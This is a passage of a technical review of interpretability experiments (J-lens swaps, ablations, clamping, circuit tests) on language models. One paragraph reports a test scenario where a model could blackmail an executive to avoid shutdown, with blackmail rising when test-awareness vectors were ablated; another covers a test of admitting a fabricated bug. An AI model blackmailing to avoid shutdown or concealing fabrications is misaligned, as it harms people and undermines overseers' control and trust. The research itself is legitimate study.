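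Some swaps change a decision rather than a fact. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at the start of that line changed the ending to "the morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme. In another prompt, the model had to choose between A and B depending on whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. Swapping the vectors for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both directions. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda finds no good alternative explanation for this result.

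A component may still be doing causal work when a swap fails. The 192 swaps mentioned in the section on chance applied each exchange to four questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. Swaps tended to fail when the activation had little resemblance to the source concept's J-lens vector before the swap. The number-word swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in the J-space but in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

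### Whether the swap brings the answer with it

A swap of intermediate concepts may succeed for the wrong reason. In the example above, if the vector for "6" has a cosine of 0.2 with "ant" and 0.1 with "spider", the swap adds 0.48 to the activation's inner product with "6". The swap would then push the model directly towards the new answer, without any step from the animal to its number of legs.

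Nanda describes a subtler version of this problem. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction that means "capital city", and likewise for Beijing and China. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could then work out "France" and "capital city" in parallel and add them. Swapping the France vector for the China vector would produce Beijing, even though the model never used the country to look up the city.

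Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the intermediate concept works only because the swapped concept contains some of the answer. They compared this swap with swapping the answer, starting each at different depths. If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which Nanda accepts as evidence against this explanation. But in Nanda's partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained linearly related pairs like France and Paris. A successful swap on such pairs is weak evidence of two-step reasoning unless the intermediate swap also takes effect earlier than the answer swap.

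Longer calculations are better evidence. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. In its J-lens readings, 21 appeared first, 42 about eight layers later (with depth scaled to 0–100), and 49 only near the end. Gurnee and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, and found that each value affected the answer at about the depth where it appeared in the J-lens readings. The arithmetic results did not replicate in Nanda's tests on Qwen, which Nanda attributes to either experimental error or the weaker model.

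### Ablating the component

A network can respond to an injection or a swap even if it rarely relies on the component. Ablation tests whether the network relies on it. For one direction $v$ of length 1, the edit to the activation $h$ is $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$.

At each token position, over a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's projections on the ten J-lens vectors that were most active there. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens without the ablation, because removing those could lower a score simply by stopping the model from saying the answer. When Wang and Reid ablated the direction for the answer in Qwen3.6-27B, 53% of correct answers survived, compared with 72% when they ablated the concept that the question was about and 100% when they ablated an unrelated word.

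The light, medium and heavy ablations differed only in the range of layers they covered. On two-hop prompts, which Sonnet 4.5 normally answers almost perfectly, heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero. On ordinary text, it changed the model's top prediction at far fewer positions. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The text stayed fluent, but the predictions became more generic.

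Gurnee and colleagues then tested fourteen tasks, with an undisturbed copy of the smaller model Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

| Result of ablation in Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
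| Score well below undisturbed Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, trivia questions (TriviaQA), summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), as two tasks: much more robust with written steps than with a direct answer |

Trivia questions are in the second group even though they mostly require recall, so the results don't divide neatly into reasoning and everything else. Another possible explanation is that the tasks that survived only require the model to choose among options or copy from a text, which a damaged model may still manage. The mathematics problems count against this explanation, because writing out a solution was more robust than giving only a number, even though it takes far more free text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold the intermediate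 results instead.

The exception for likely outputs may also be too narrow for long answers. If it covers only the words that could come next, the ablation can still remove a word the model has planned for later in the line. Some of the damage to sonnets and translations could then come from losing planned words rather than from losing reasoning.

A control needs to remove a comparable share of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues ablated random directions over the medium range of layers as one control, but ten purely random directions account for almost none of an activation's squared length. The ten most active J-lens vectors account for much more, so even a harmless component could look important next to such a control. Wang and Reid made the comparison somewhat fairer by ablating the J-lens vectors of random tokens. In Qwen3.6-27B, ablating the ten J-lens vectors that best approximated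 the activation left 64% of correct answers intact, against 97% for ten random tokens. The difference is clear, but accuracy fell much less than in Sonnet 4.5, where it collapsed.

Some effects of ablation are hard to explain as damage because they differ with depth. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name either the country described or a country the sentence did not describe. Ablating the "France" vector in late layers made the model less likely to say France in both cases. Ablating it in earlier layers hardly affected how often the model named France correctly, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large ablation of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

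Running the same ablation on a model that lacks the behaviour also helps distinguish a specific effect from general damage. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody interrupted it during the test. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. General damage would probably have affected both. On a second test, the ablation raised both scores, from 0.05 to 0.23 in the trained model and from 0.38 to 0.48 in the original, so the evidence there is weaker.

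Ablation results are also harder to interpret when the model writes long outputs. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were ablated, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that the ablation may simply have kept the model from writing those words, and that what a model has already written affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some of the effect to be real.

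An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the component has no causal role. The ablation may be incomplete, because J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the network uses. If a vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction, removing the activation's projection on it leaves 64% of the activity along the true direction. The network may also compensate for the loss. When Wang and Reid ablated a single concept's direction in Ouro's second pass, all 42 answers stayed correct, because the later passes restored the concept. When they ablated ten directions in the same pass, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct.

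### Comparing the component with the remainder

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swaps with the J-space component and the remainder separately, to compare the J-space with whatever else carries the same information.

For the naming task, the researchers split concept vectors and rescaled every edit to the same length. For the two-hop questions, they split their probes for unstated intermediates. Neither kind of vector comes from the J-lens, so the choice of method doesn't favour the J-space in advance.

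| What the swap exchanges | Naming task: target in the top five | Two-hop questions: predicted answer first (90 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two concepts | 88% | 60% |
| J-space components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

At equal length, the J-space component was about twelve times as effective as the remainder on the naming task. The two-hop result is more important because of how the J-lens selects its vectors, and the gap there is smaller. With 90 independent prompts, the 95% interval is about 51–70% for the component and 20–38% for the remainder. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the remainder also has a substantial effect.

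The injection experiment had a similar result. Injecting the J-space component made the model report the concept almost as often as injecting the J-lens vector did, while injecting the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. Two separate questions are whether such edits put the network into states it never reaches on its own, and what effect rescaling has.

Each of these swaps also creates a conflict. When Gurnee and colleagues replace China with France in the J-space component, the remainder still represents China. When they swap the remainders instead, the J-space component still represents China. The success rates therefore show which part tends to determine the answer when the two conflict. In normal operation both parts represent the same country, and either might be enough to produce the answer.

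### Clamping and mediation

Swapping the remainders still changed the answer on 28% of two-hop prompts. The remainders might affect the answer without going through the J-space, or they might cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. To tell these apart, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainders again but held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run. For two-hop prompts, these were the coordinates of the tokens in the probe's J-space component and of the token that names the concept. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%. On the naming task it fell from 5% to zero, and in the injection experiment it fell to nearly zero.

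Clamping is a form of mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and social scientists use to ask how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the rate of the predicted answer, where $x$ is 1 if the experimenter swaps the remainders and 0 otherwise, and $m$ stands for the J-lens coordinates. Without the swap the coordinates take the values $M_0$, and with it the values $M_1$. The total effect then splits into two parts:

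$$Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0) = \underbrace{Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0)}_{\text{through the J-space}}$$

The clamped run provides $Y(1, M_0)$. If the undisturbed model almost never gives the swapped-in answer, the total effect is 28 percentage points and the direct effect is 6. The other 22 points, about four fifths of the total, depend on the change in the J-space.

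Medical researchers cannot observe a treated patient whose mediating variable has stayed at its untreated value. They have to estimate the outcome in that case, and hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome can bias the estimate. In a neural network, researchers can create this combination and measure the result, so mediation analysis is far more reliable there than in most fields that use it.

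The split is still not unique. One could instead leave the remainder unchanged, insert the coordinates $M_1$ from the swapped run, and measure $Y(0, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$. If either route alone can change the answer, this indirect effect and the direct effect each equal the total effect, so they add up to twice the total. If the answer changes only when both routes carry the new concept, both effects are zero. The two versions of the indirect effect agree only when the routes don't interact.

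Interaction is likely here, because the clamp blocks a route and also keeps the original concept active in the J-space, where it can override the remainder's direct effect. The 6% may therefore understate the remainder's own influence. A useful variant would hold the coordinates at a neutral value, such as their average over many concepts, so that the J-space favours neither answer. The clamp could also be too weak, since the new concept might enter the J-space through a related word that the clamp doesn't cover. Part of the 6% would then pass through the J-space as well.

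### Formal tests for circuits

Similar questions arose earlier in research on circuits, small sets of connections in a network that are thought to carry out one task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. The circuit should perform like the whole model, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts.

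The equivalence test runs the circuit alone, replacing the inputs from all other connections with zeros or with values from an altered prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the full model's score on a random input. The hypothesis is

$$\left|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value Shi and colleagues used, the circuit should beat the model on 40–60% of inputs. Because the test counts wins regardless of their size, a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes.

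For the independence test, researchers knock out the circuit and score the remaining model on each input. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, these scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. If inputs that were easy for the full model are still relatively easy for the remaining model, some of the relevant information must lie outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence with a statistic that can detect nonlinear relationships, and compare it with the values from shuffling which scores are paired together.

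In a minimal circuit, every connection makes a difference. Removing a connection nearly always changes the score slightly, so Shi and colleagues set a standard for a negligible change. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record the change in score. After repeating this many times, they call a connection in the original circuit unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing most of the randomly added ones did.

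They applied the three tests to six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, which the network's designers wrote into it, passed all three. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality. The circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 failed every test. One identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and about 20% of its connections could be removed without much loss. The other picks a year later than a given one, and about half of its connections could be removed without much loss.

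Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a departure from the ideal. Small samples make passing easy. With 20 inputs, a circuit that truly beats the model on 70% of inputs would pass the equivalence test about nine times out of ten. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss departures from the ideal.

Shi and colleagues also proposed two looser tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits of a chosen size. Both GPT-2 circuits did, even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's connections. The partial necessity test checks whether knocking out the circuit does more harm than knocking out a random one. All four natural circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model.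 But when the replacement values came from an altered prompt rather than being zeros, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out either GPT-2 circuit alone. They conclude that the harm from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

The J-space experiments of 2026 work with directions instead of connections, and they are closer to the looser tests than to the strict ones. Ablating J-lens vectors and random directions tests partial necessity. A swap shows that changing the component is enough to change the answer, which is much weaker than showing that the component is sufficient when run alone. A network that kept only the J-space component of each activation would lose most of its information about grammar and would surely fail the equivalence test. Advocates of the J-space don't claim otherwise. The independence test is more relevant to their claim that multi-step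 reasoning depends on the J-space. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was near zero under heavy ablation, which fits that claim. But 64% of answers survived in Qwen3.6-27B, which suggests that much of the relevant information remained elsewhere, at least after the removal of only ten directions.

### What passing every test leaves open

A component that passes all of these tests may not be the only one that would. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space component with all the rest of the activations at once. The rest mixes many kinds of information, most of which may be irrelevant to the question, so a small part of it could be as influential as the J-space and go unnoticed in the average. Finding such a part would require splitting up the rest and testing the pieces.

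The tests also don't single out the J-lens vectors as the directions the network uses. Gurnee and colleagues built another set of vectors by averaging activations just before a given word was due and correcting for the overall mean and covariance. On the 50 two-hop prompts, swaps along these vectors worked only slightly less often than swaps along J-lens vectors. Both sets probably approximate the same underlying directions, so a successful swap is better evidence that those directions exist than it is for either method of finding them.

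Showing that a component affects the output does not explain how the network computes or uses it. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding its algorithm, and places the J-lens in the first category. A swap can show that "spider" affects the answer, but not which parts of the network computed "spider" from the mention of webs, or how later layers get from the animal to the number 8. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

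The strongest evidence supports the claim that the J-space is more influential than other carriers of the same information, but it still comes only from Anthropic's own models. Wang and Reid reproduced many of the swaps and ablations outside Anthropic, but their eleven families of experiments don't include the split into component and remainder or the clamping that goes with it.

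## Ruling out effects created by the test itself

An edit can change a model's answer as predicted and still mislead us about how the model normally reaches its answers. The edit may be larger than any change the network makes on its own, or it may work through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. Ablation can instead understate a part's role, because the rest of the network may compensate for its loss.

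### Equal length and natural length

Gurnee and colleagues give the J-space component of a concept vector and the remainder the same length before comparing them. This helps make the comparison fair, because longer edits usually have larger effects, but it scales the two parts by very different amounts. If the component has 6.5% of the vector's squared length, stretching it to the length of the whole vector multiplies it by 3.9, while the remainder grows by only 3%.

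| Component's share of squared length | Component's factor to reach full length | Remainder's factor to reach full length | Remainder's natural length divided by component's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 3.9 | 1.03 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.05 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 2.6 | 1.08 | 2.4 |

An equal-length test therefore measures potency, the effect per unit of length. If effects grow in proportion to length, the last column shows how many times as potent as the remainder a component must be to contribute as much. For a component with a 6.5% share, the figure is 3.8.

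In the naming task, the component succeeded on 59% of trials and the remainder on 5%. This twelvefold difference can overstate the difference in potency, because a trial counts as a success only if the push is strong enough to move the target word into the top five. Suppose, for illustration, that the push needed varies between trials and is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A success rate of 59% then corresponds to a push of 3.2, and 5% to a push of 1.4. The component would be only 2.4 times as potent, and the remainder would push harder than the component if both had their natural lengths.

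Gurnee and colleagues state that they rescaled every perturbation "to the same magnitude", but this doesn't specify what that magnitude was. If it was the length of the whole concept vector, the component was scaled up to almost four times its natural size. If it was the component's own length, the remainder was scaled down to about a quarter of its natural size, and we could infer little about the remainder's normal effect from its low success rate.

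The injection experiment is more informative because it used a range of strengths. The remainder produced few reports of the injected concept even at several times the strength that worked best for the J-space component. The two components' natural lengths differ by a factor of about 3.8, so this range roughly covers a comparison at those lengths. The J-space component therefore probably has the larger effect on what the model reports even when neither component is rescaled.

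The description of the two-hop experiment doesn't mention rescaling, and the swap formula makes it largely unnecessary. Doubling the length of both vectors in the formula halves the activation's coordinates along them, so the edit stays the same. The size of the edit depends on how much of each vector the activation already contains. If Gurnee and colleagues applied the formula directly to the parts of their probes, rescaling cannot explain why the J-space components succeeded more often than the remainders.

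The clamping results also avoid part of the problem. Clamping doesn't enlarge anything, so the finding that the remainder works mostly through the J-space doesn't depend on an oversized J-space component. But clamping can't show whether the component at its natural length would determine the answer when the remainder represents something else. One could test this by swapping each part at its natural length and at several multiples of it, then plotting the success rates. If swapping the component changes the answer only at four times its natural length, the network is sensitive to the component but may not normally rely on it.

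### Edits that are too large or too noisy

Some of the J-space swaps are deliberately stronger than normal. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the activation had a coordinate of 5.6 for "spider" and 0.8 for "ant", and a normal swap exchanges the two. A double-strength swap changes them to −4.0 and 10.4. The J-space allows no negative weights, and the new "ant" coordinate is almost twice the original "spider" coordinate. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the 192 swaps described earlier, the number of successes rose from 76 to 101. The extra 25 suggest that the edits pointed in a useful direction, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary processing.

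Researchers have a reason to use such strong edits, because ablating an imprecise J-lens vector removes only part of a concept. A stronger edit removes more of it but, as Nanda points out, also magnifies the error in the vector. If the vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction, as in the earlier example, cancelling one unit of activity along the true direction means subtracting 1.67 units of the J-lens vector. This also changes the activation by 1.33 units at right angles to the true direction, which is more than the one unit cancelled.

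A good control edit therefore matches the real edit in size and disturbs something the activation contains. Random directions usually fail the second requirement. Gurnee and colleagues used stricter controls when they tested how models describe experience. They asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness while ablating the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, in the first third of the layers where the J-space has meaningful content. A language model then judged whether the replies used experiential language. The ablation sharply reduced such language in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while control edits of the same size at the same layers and positions left it near normal.

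For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also built controls from directions stored from the model's own activations on unrelated text. At each position, these controls weaken the activation along whichever stored direction it most resembles. In one version, they first removed the J-space part of each direction. The same design would suit the ablations that lowered accuracy on two-hop questions, where the reported control used random directions.

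Faults in the software can also create effects. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment with 38 runs for each combination of input, direction and layer. One run uses the real edit, one uses an edit for a different operation, 32 use random edits of equal length, and four check for software faults by using edits that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself. If one of those four changes the output, something in the procedure other than the intended edit is responsible. With 32 random edits, the smallest possible p-value for a single comparison is 1/33, or about 3%.

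### Dormant pathways

An edit of normal size can still work through a route that the network does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network of three hidden units. In a version with numbers filled in, an input $x$ produces

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output $y$ equals the input, and the information travels through $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always zero, so its pathway is dormant.

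The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lies halfway between the first two units. A researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in the activation's projection on this direction from a run on $x = 5$. The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network returns for an input of 5. The patch produced this output by taking information from the irrelevant first unit and writing it into the dormant second one, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction normally carries the input to the output.

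A larger patch reveals the problem. Copying the first two units in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so patching the whole plane has no effect, even though patching one direction in it had a large effect.

Such directions are easy to find by searching for large effects. Let $g$ contain the slopes of the output and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations. To first order, copying the whole activation changes the output by $g \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the projection on a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by $(g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, and the largest value this can reach is

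$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert + g \cdot \Delta\big)$$

The best direction lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$. In the plane of the first two units, $g = (0, 2)$ and $\Delta = (4, 0)$, so copying the whole plane has an effect of 0, while copying only the best direction has an effect of 4. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), an analysis of interventions along learned directions, also concludes that a learned direction can have an effect when copying the whole state has almost none.

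Checking the edit's length would not reveal this. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the edit is a projection of the natural difference between two activations, so it can never be longer than that difference. In the example, the edit has length 2.8 and the natural difference has length 5.7.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a language model's circuit for choosing the indirect object of a sentence. Patching one direction in the hidden units of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, reduced the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP increased the difference by only 8%. But *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues judged to be genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. A larger effect from patching a part than from patching the whole is therefore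 a reason to investigate further, but not proof of an illusion.

They suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output and patch along what is left. In the toy network, this leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would be evidence against an illusion. The second is to compare how much natural activations vary along the connected and disconnected parts. If they vary very little along the connected part, that part is probably dormant.

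According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the effects of such patches can still be meaningful. One reason to take this seriously is that real pathways are often not entirely dormant. Suppose the second unit is $0.1x$ instead of zero and the third is $0.8x$, so that the output still equals the input. Copying the first two units in full from the run on 5 now changes the output from 1 to 1.8, while the patch along the halfway direction changes it to 5.4. The direction includes a working route, but the patch makes that route look 5.5 times as influential as it is.

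Later work also distinguishes between harmless and harmful departures from natural activations. A departure is harmless if it changes only things that don't affect behaviour, such as the first unit in the toy network, and harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, as changing the second unit does. So an unnatural activation is not by itself a reason to dismiss a result.

J-lens vectors should be less prone to this illusion than directions found by searching. If a direction has no effect on the final state in any context, every Jacobian maps it to zero, and so does their average. Every J-lens vector is then at right angles to that direction, so it can't pick up information from a unit like the first one. A second reason is that patching along the slope vector $g$ changes the output by $g \cdot \Delta$, the same amount as copying the whole activation. J-lens vectors are averages of such slopes,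 so they should behave more like $g$ than like the halfway direction. Both arguments rely on first-order effects, which may not describe large edits well.

A J-lens vector could still point along a dormant direction, one that has strong effects but is never naturally active. A normal swap partly guards against this because it only exchanges amounts the activation already contains, so it changes almost nothing if both are near zero. In the spider example, "spider" was also among the top readings before the edit. Injections add a vector whether or not it was already present, so they are weaker evidence about the normal process.

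### Directions chosen for their effects

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so finding that they affect the output is partly circular. The J-lens vector for a token $q$ is $v_q = J_\ell^{\top} w_q$, where $w_q$ is the token's unembedding vector. Ignoring the final normalisation, a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along this vector changes the average score of token $r$ by

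$$\varepsilon\, v_r \cdot v_q$$

When the two tokens are the same, the change is $\varepsilon \lVert v_q \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. Adding a little "rugby" to the activation therefore makes the model more likely, on average, to say "rugby". This follows from the construction and accounts for part of the high success rate on the naming task. When the tokens differ, the change can have either sign. The construction also doesn't determine what happens in a particular context or after a large edit.

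Two mathematical analyses describe more precisely what the J-lens finds. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the averaged Jacobian with linear regression. If $f(h)$ is the average final state that follows from an activation $h$, and the activations have a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \operatorname{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

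The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of the final state. If the equality holds, the J-lens shows what the activation predicts about the model's future outputs. The equality fails when activations are not normally distributed, and even the best linear prediction misses nonlinear effects. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank towards the end of the network. Yan and colleagues suggest that the larger errors in early layers are why the J-lens works poorly there.

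Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, partly because of their extreme values. Their own account does not need this assumption. For a direction $u$ of length 1, they write the strength of the averaged Jacobian as a product:

$$\lVert J_\ell u \rVert = a(u)\,\rho_\tau(u)\,\rho_c(u)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect of a small push along $u$, $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that survives averaging over later token positions, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of that which survives averaging over contexts. For example, a direction with $a = 10$, $\rho_\tau = 0.5$ and $\rho_c = 0.3$ has a strength of 1.5. One with $a = 4$, $\rho_\tau = 0.9$ and $\rho_c = 0.8$ has a strength of 2.9, so the lens favours it. The topic of a document is likely to have steady effects, while a word's part of speech matters mostly for the next few words.

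Ostrow and colleagues tested this account on small transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. The account can therefore predict what the lens finds in a simple network, but these tests don't show that it describes large language models equally well.

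The J-lens is therefore guaranteed to find directions with large and consistent effects on the model's words. Its construction does not guarantee that these directions are active on a given text, hold unspoken intermediate results or take part in reasoning, so evidence of any of these properties is not simply a result of how the lens is built.

The lens might also mostly detect preparation for the next word. Yan and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-8B by rebuilding the lens without the effect of each position on its own output. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate was among the lens's top ten words. Across six kinds of task, the average count fell from 18.7 to 15.0, but on two-hop questions it stayed almost the same, at 16.8 compared with 16.6. A lens built only from same-position effects scored 13.3 on those questions. The two-hop readings therefore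 do not depend on the lens's connection to the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output from each layer. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. But swaps along its vectors changed the answers to two-hop questions substantially more often. This is hard to explain if J-lens vectors are just early versions of the output.

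The comparison between the J-space component and the remainder is also partly circular. Splitting a concept vector with J-lens vectors puts much of what affects the model's words into the component and leaves what doesn't in the remainder, so the component has a built-in advantage on the naming task. The advantage is smaller on two-hop questions, where the correct output is a different word from the swapped concept, but any set of influential directions might do better than the remainder.

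One could test this by building a dictionary from vectors $J_\ell^{\top} r$, where random vectors $r$ replace the unembedding vectors. These directions would use the same averaged Jacobian but would not correspond to words. One would then take a component from this dictionary with the same share of variance as the J-space component and repeat the swaps. If these swaps changed the answers as often as the J-space swaps, the success would come from the network's general sensitivity to such directions, not from the J-lens vectors for particular words.

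The results of an experiment on the language of a text are much harder to attribute to the construction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the J-lens vector for each passage's language with that of another language while the model processed the question. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and it gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. A vector that only made French words more likely should have disrupted the continuation too. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence alone doesn't explain the difference.

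### Answers hidden in the swap

In the depth comparison described earlier, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% of the network's depth before the answer swap. This is the main evidence that intermediate swaps don't just carry the answer with them. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers, so the gap is about four sampled layers, which is too large to be an accident of the sampling. But the comparison covers only successful swaps, and 17% is a median, so some of those swaps may still have worked by carrying the answer.

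Nanda explains that depth matters because swapping "France" or "Paris" should have a similar effect in the middle layers if both worked by conveying a general idea of Frenchness. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate ("France") was much more effective there. The greater success of answer swaps in Qwen 3.6 27B does not show that Qwen skips the intermediate step, because changing the answer directly should work either way.

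Another simple control is to remove the answer from the edit. Before swapping "spider" for "ant", one can subtract the edit's projection on the plane of the J-lens vectors for "8" and "6". If the answer still changes to 6, the change didn't depend on the part of the edit that was removed. Clamping the coordinates for "8" and "6" during the early layers would also stop those layers from writing the answer along the two vectors, but the clamp must end before the network normally computes the answer.

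An arithmetic test does not depend on such adjustments. For the earlier prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues replaced one of the intermediate results, 21 or 42, with 63 in Sonnet 4.5's activations. Replacing 42 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 contained a hidden answer, it should have pushed the model towards the same answer both times.

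The second swap also rules out a simple additive account, in which the model represents numbers along a line and a swap moves its answer by the difference between the two numbers. On that account, replacing 42 with 63 would add 21 to the answer and give 70, as observed. But replacing 21 with 63 would add 42 and give 91, whereas the observed answer was 133. The model evidently doubled the new number before adding 7. This is a single prompt, but it is better evidence of step-by-step computation than many swaps between countries and their capitals.

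### Compensation after ablation

When ablating a component has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or other parts of the network may have replaced what it supplied. Suppose the correct answer normally scores 10 and the next-highest answer scores 6. Removing a component lowers the correct answer's score by 5, but later layers then add 4, so it ends at 9. The model still answers correctly, and the correct answer's score falls by only 1, although the component normally contributes 5.

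To measure the compensation, one can repeat the ablation while holding the later parts' outputs at their values from a run without the ablation. In the example, the score would fall to 5 and the answer would change. This measures what the component normally supplies, whereas the ordinary ablation measures how well the network performs without it. In a deep network, one should hold fixed only the parts suspected of compensating, because fixing all the later parts would also block the component's own indirect effects.

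A network can compensate completely for an ablation. In the looped model Ouro, later passes restored a concept that Wang and Reid had removed. Gurnee and colleagues make this recovery harder by ablating at every layer in a band, each time removing the J-lens vectors most active at that layer. If one layer restores a concept along its J-lens vector, the next ablation can remove it again. But the network could still recover the information along other directions, or in layers after the band.

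This also affects how to interpret the difference between their light and heavy ablations, which cover different ranges of layers. Heavy ablation might do more damage because the additional layers perform more of the reasoning, or because it leaves fewer layers in which the network can recover. To separate these explanations, one could ablate bands of equal width at different depths and check after each band whether the removed concept returns.

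Some compensation happens without any backup pathway. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it, so removing part of an activation scales up the rest. If the removed part has 10% of the squared length, the rest grows by about 5%. If it has 75%, the rest doubles. This matters little for a component as small as the J-space but is a serious concern for large components. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value prevents this rescaling.

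Backup copies are a greater problem because each can hide the importance of the other. Suppose the J-space component and the remainder both represent "spider", and either is enough for the correct answer. Removing "spider" from one of them then has no effect, and a researcher who tested only single ablations would conclude that neither matters. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can remove the concept from the J-space component alone, from the remainder alone and from both. If accuracy falls only when the concept is removed from both, they are backups for each other. If removing it from the J-space component alone lowers accuracy nearly as much as removing it from both, the remainder cannot replace that component. The edits must also stop either part from restoring the concept in the other, since otherwise a single ablation may not remove it.

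## Judging the size of the effect

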